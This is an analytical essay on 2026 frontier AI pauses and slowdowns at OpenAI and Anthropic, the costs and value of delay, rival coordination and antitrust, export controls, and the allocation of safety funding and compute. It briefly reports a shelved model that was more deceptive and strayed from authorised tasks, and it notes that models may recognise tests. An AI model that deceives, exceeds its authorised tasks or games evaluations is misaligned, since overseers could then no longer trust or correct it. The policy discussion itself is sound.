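OpenAI was the first of the two companies to stop work. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical at hacking. During the pause, staff strengthened the isolation of research systems and extended monitoring to more of them. The largest planned training run remained on hold while the company experimented on a smaller scale.

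Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. This is the best evidence so far that a written commitment can change what a company does, but it is weakened by the break-in, which gave OpenAI a second reason to stop.

OpenAI also adopted what amounts to a small if-then commitment for its monitors. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

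Anthropic, by contrast, said four days before OpenAI's announcement that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI paused again after the September incident, this time stopping both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company said on 23 October it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI planned a new training run with better alignment for the model involved in the incident, instead of continuing the old run.

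On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving a finished product because of its behaviour cost OpenAI more than rescheduling a training run would have. But the public can't check whether the later model passed because it was better aligned or better at recognising the tests.

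In a September essay, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

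OpenAI paused while it still had a commitment to do so, and Anthropic slowed down even though it had dropped its own commitment to pause. With so few cases, nobody can say how much the written policies mattered.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's computer model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

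The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods and testing them on smaller models, so a model that starts training in January will benefit from six weeks of discoveries that a November model would have missed. The company mainly loses the new model's help with research during those weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets progress back by about two and a half days, compared with the full 42 if the company had stopped all its research.

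A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Amodei has proposed that the law should forbid companies to use a significantly better model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland gives median estimates of how far each would postpone two milestones, assuming that companies kept it up:

| Waiting period for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
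| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer period also generously assumes that the period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The six-week delay looks better when judged by its stated purpose. The model can't be stolen before it exists, so Anthropic's security staff get the full six weeks to prepare to protect it. If the AI Futures estimate is right, the delay also sets Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, although Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That loss is worth accepting for six weeks of security work, though the delay does little for people outside the company who need more time to prepare.

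Other changes at Anthropic may matter more than the pause in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there, that would slow capabilities and speed up safety work.

### When waiting is worth its cost

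A delay reduces risk only if something useful happens during it. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Releasing it six weeks later would cost its builder and customers $400 million. That money is wasted if nobody does anything new in those six weeks, but if engineers use the time to halve the risk, they reduce the expected loss by $500 million, which is more than the delay costs.

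Waiting for information can be worthwhile if the information could change the decision. For example, there is good reason to wait six weeks for an audit if the developer would fix any faults it found, but no reason to wait if the developer would release the model regardless. The case for waiting is strongest before an irreversible step, since a company can withdraw a model from its own service but can't recover stolen weights.

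Competition can cancel the gain from a delay. If customers switch to a less careful company for the six weeks, and this raises the chance of a $50 billion disaster by half a percentage point, the expected loss rises by $250 million. The delay then saves only $250 million overall, which no longer justifies its $400 million cost. A company that expects this has a legitimate reason not to wait, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate how reckless its rivals are.

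These conditions suggest tying the length of a delay to the work people need to finish. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that pacing is about giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than about a fixed delay. It is difficult to know when companies have met those standards. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that how long companies keep up these efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

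OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would make stopping the default. The company concedes that such safety arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The rule would make unnoticed danger signs less of a problem, since developers couldn't continue merely because nobody had seen one. But a company could still write a persuasive argument for a dangerous model.

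The AI Futures Project thinks this makes safety cases the wrong basis for pacing at present. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects decisions to block a model to involve contested judgements, though he still wants the government to have that power. His group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could enforce a cap, or a waiting period, without understanding the model. Both would slow down safe models as much as dangerous ones, but that seems acceptable while nobody can reliably tell them apart.

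### Agreements between rivals

If every leading company slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*).

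OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern monitorability, a sensible choice because overseers are already losing the ability to monitor AI systems. But OpenAI has not said where the limit would be or how a company would pass, and rivals would find those details hardest to agree on.

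Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Such agreements usually leave customers paying more for less. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

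*dario, please!* (POP RDI; RET;, 2026), a hostile blog post, treats the request for a waiver as part of an attempt by the leading companies to regulate themselves and handicap everyone else. The post offers little evidence about Amodei's motives, but the worry is reasonable. If all companies slow down by the same amount, the leaders keep their lead and may face less pressure to cut prices. An agreement could protect both the public and the participating companies' profits, and a court would have trouble separating the two.

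Companies can probably do much of the useful work together without a broad antitrust exemption. They can warn one another about security flaws and compare testing methods without discussing prices or release dates. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Agreeing on a date for a pause is legally much riskier than sharing a warning. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of that risk, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. It would also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement.

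### Buying time with export controls

An American law can't slow down Chinese developers directly, so the time available for a domestic slowdown depends partly on how far behind they are. In 2025, Amodei hoped that export controls on advanced chips could create a lead of one or two years. In November 2026 he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

A country can use that lead only once. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese developers will catch up after 18 months, by which time the Americans will have made nine months of progress, so the slowdown will have given them nine extra months. Stopping completely would also give them nine, because the Chinese developers would catch up in nine months. Tighter controls could add to the lead if they slowed Chinese development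 further, but not quickly, since Chinese companies keep the chips they already have.

Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls while it pursues cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents. Lifland thinks a lead of this length is far too short. His group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

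The two plans differ mainly in how long they assume it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. If a year of careful work is enough, export controls might provide most of that time, and a pause that gave up the lead would be a mistake. If it takes ten years, no plausible chip policy will provide enough time, and the controls are useful mainly as something to offer in a negotiation. Nobody can settle this by looking at current models, because the extra time is needed partly to develop the tools that would show whether a model is safe.

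## How money and staff are divided now, and the case for moving them

Using a delay well takes money and skilled staff, and it is hard to tell how much of either now goes to interpretability, inspection, resilience or other safety work. The available figures can't be added into a meaningful total, because companies report shares of their computing power, charities report commitments that may take years to pay out, and governments pay for much of the useful work under other names.

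### What AI companies spend

Anthropic has published the most direct company figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) argued that the public should be able to see how AI companies divide their computing power, and gave some of the company's own numbers. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%.

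The 6% figure covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The company dropped METR's planned check, so readers have to trust the figure without it.

No one can convert the 6% into dollars either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that sum includes the computers that serve customers, while the 6% applies only to research and leaves out salaries. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending has categories for research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, but none for safety.

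### What charities have promised

The largest charitable funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments by year:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and training people for the field | Biosecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
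| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. These are commitments, so the money will reach researchers more slowly than the table suggests. For example, Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

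Coefficient doesn't list policy work in the AI total, although it funds some, and it doesn't separate interpretability from other technical research. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an older LessWrong analysis that did divide Coefficient's grants by type. It found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. But $28 million is a sixth of what Coefficient reports for that year under its broader heading, so the 68% may not apply to the rest.

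Charities' figures also overlap. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient among the main supporters. Adding FAR.AI's total to Coefficient's would count some of the money twice.

Two newer funders are large, but most of the money they have promised is for other purposes. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to invest at least $1 billion in a year across four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Fortune (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, will run the resilience work, which covers "new challenges that inevitably arise from more capable AI". This work could include testing models as well as strengthening society's defences.

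The Foundation has been more specific about its community grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 American community organisations and a second of $9.5 million, with another $50 million committed for 2026. These grants may do a lot of good, but they do not fund work on the safety of advanced AI.

In October, Anthropic announced its own fund, to which it will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The money is for nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic's safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company, so the fund's size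 is a poor guide to how much that research will receive.

### Government money, and people

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a programme of about £15 million for outside researchers. Its backers included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences as well as public bodies, so not all of the money is government spending. That same month, the US government called for investment in interpretability in its AI Action Plan, including a programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The plan did not specify an amount, and it is unclear how much new money has followed.

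Spending on resilience is the hardest to count because most of it is not recorded as AI spending. When a hospital replaces its backup system, the cost appears in its computing budget. Figures for "AI safety" therefore leave out much of the spending that would help in an AI emergency, and a comparison based on them would make resilience look more neglected than it is.

Staff numbers are harder to find than spending figures. METR provides one of the few clear counts, about 35 employees, but even they do a mixture of research, evaluation and policy work. Coefficient says that staff time limits its own growth, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, money for training and recruitment may achieve more than another grant to a team that can't fill its vacancies.

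### What experts would fund

Spending figures can't show which work deserves more money. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, put that question to researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 people, of whom 53 responded. The survey divided technical research into 105 areas, and the respondents rated the ones they knew about from 1 to 5 on two scales:

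- Importance measured how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability measured how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The survey multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25. These came top:

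| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
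| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. Many respondents were also invited because they had published on one of the areas, and specialists may overrate their own subject. The high ranking of work to improve tests for dangerous abilities is more believable, since six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about this.

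Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. All were either security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights, or attempts to understand models deeply, such as reverse-engineering how they reason. The latter is often what people have in mind when they ask for more interpretability funding. But the respondents were judging what $10 million could do, so a funder able to give $160 million to one organisation shouldn't treat the low tractability scores as a reason to avoid these areas. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they need larger programmes lasting several years.

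The survey left out governance, so it can't show whether a charity should pay for tests or for people who draft laws. It also came before the incidents of 2026 and much of the evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. Better tests may be even more valuable now, but they are probably harder to build than the respondents assumed.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) aims to identify points of broad agreement. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to it after a meeting in April 2025. It sorts research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. Because it draws on suggestions from so many people, it is a good guide to what the field considers worthwhile, but it doesn't identify what to cut.

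The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), raised societal resilience to a fourth main area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In child safety, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacles are agreeing on common standards and getting companies to adopt them. Funding inspection and standards might do a lot to remove these obstacles, whereas more laboratory research would do little.

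### The next dollar

When funders decide where to add or cut money, they need to compare what the next dollar would achieve in each field, because the average result of past spending can mislead them. A field with an excellent record can be a poor place for more money if its first grants paid for the best researchers and the most obvious experiments, leaving weaker projects for the next donor.

Suppose interpretability receives $100 million a year and governance $40 million, and that the benefit of each grows with the logarithm of its funding. Every doubling then adds the same amount, so going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Suppose also that interpretability has a weight of 3 and governance a weight of 1, because a given percentage increase in funding does three times as much good in interpretability. With spending in millions of dollars,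 the total benefit is

3 × ln(interpretability) + 1 × ln(governance).

The value of the next million spent on a field is roughly the field's weight divided by its current funding. That comes to 3/100, or 0.030, for interpretability and 1/40, or 0.025, for governance. The next million is therefore worth more in interpretability, even though governance has less than half as much funding.

The $140 million is best split so that the next million would be equally valuable in either field. Interpretability should therefore get $105 million and governance $35 million, a three-to-one ratio. At that split, another million is worth about 0.029 in either field.

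Moving that $5 million from governance to interpretability would bring an improvement of only about 0.013, because the loss in governance would cancel most of the gain in interpretability. Giving interpretability $430,000 of new money would achieve the same improvement. When a budget is already close to the best split, funders would do better to look for new money, or for better projects within each field, than to argue over moving a few million dollars between fields.

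Which way money should move also depends on weights that nobody can measure well. If governance's weight were 1.5, its next million would be worth 0.0375 and the best split would be about $93 million to $47 million. The next million is worth more in governance at any weight above 1.2, so anyone who argues that governance deserves the money because it is neglected is assuming a weight above that level.

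One funder's spending also affects the value of another's. With logarithmic returns, tripling a field's funding cuts the value of its next dollar to a third if nothing else changes. Coefficient's AI commitments will nearly triple in 2026, so a smaller donor should ask whether the best projects in the same field are already funded. But other things have changed too, and Coefficient says it still finds many opportunities it is excited about and expects to turn down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

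The curve is a poor guide when the main shortage is of people. Suppose a research group uses a grant to raise salaries and hires someone from another safety group. The field as a whole may gain nothing, because the other group has lost that person. The same money does much more good if it attracts someone who was making models more capable, or pays to train a newcomer.

Coefficient argues that a dollar spent today is worth more than one spent in two years because organisations need time to hire and expand. This supports making early grants to groups that will have to grow anyway, such as outside evaluators, even if the first few million dollars pay for little inspection.

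### Where a company could find more computing power

Computing power is often the scarce resource at an AI company, so giving more to safety research means giving less to something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take it either from serving customers or from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same dates if the computing power comes from serving customers. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

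Gan compares rules for dividing the computing power. One rule takes computing power from customers and gives most of it to safety early on. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, this rule cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the rule cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

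In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from capability research to both safety work and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress once AI does AI research) by a year. They don't expect the year to be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

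The two proposals differ partly because they count delay differently. Gan treats the loss of services as a harm and limits how late any capability can be, while Larsen and Dean want the delay itself. Gan's approach should appeal to someone who thinks safety research mainly needs more computers, but it won't help much if the research needs years of human thought or if governments need time to act. Gan's percentages also depend on the model's assumption about how quickly safety work reduces danger, and nobody has measured that rate in reality.

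Either plan would need reliable figures for how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish these figures regularly and that independent auditors verify them. This would cost very little compared with the computing power, and it would show whether Anthropic's 6%, which covers one week in July, is typical of the company.

### What each funder can do that others can't

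AI companies can study models that nobody else has, and can use the results in their products the same day. Anthropic says it keeps its interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. A charity's grant adds little if it pays for work that a company would have funded anyway. Charities have a better reason to fund research that a company would not want, such as an attempt to show that the company's preferred monitor doesn't work.

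Company money is least suitable for independent checks. Anthropic's new fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and its assets are Anthropic shares, so an evaluator that relied on its grants would know that a damaging report could reduce the fund's value. Joint efforts that companies control have the same problem. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. They know their systems well and could probably write useful standards quickly, but all three would benefit from standards they could easily meet. A pooled fund would avoid most of this problem if someone outside the companies chose the inspectors.

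Companies can also pay for political campaigns. Shares in Anthropic's fund cannot go to lobbying or political giving, but the company has separately donated to Public First Action, an advocacy group. Anthropic says the group's aims include federal AI rules, export controls on chips, and regulation of the most pressing risks. It argues that such rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Even if that is true, legislators still need advice from people who don't depend on an AI company's money.

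Charities can move faster than governments and support work that has no customer. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient also helps start organisations that it thinks are missing. A charity can give an evaluator several years of funding in advance, so that the evaluator can risk losing a company's goodwill. But a charity can't make a company open its records, and its backers may have interests of their own, as Coefficient's backers have in Anthropic.

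Only governments can compel a company to admit inspectors, and they can keep paying for those inspectors through taxes or fees. They are also the natural funders of resilience, because a working water supply or an early warning of disease benefits everyone, including people who would never donate. But governments are usually slow and may struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A charity can help by paying to train inspectors or test an audit method before a law requires it, and the government can take over the cost once the method works.
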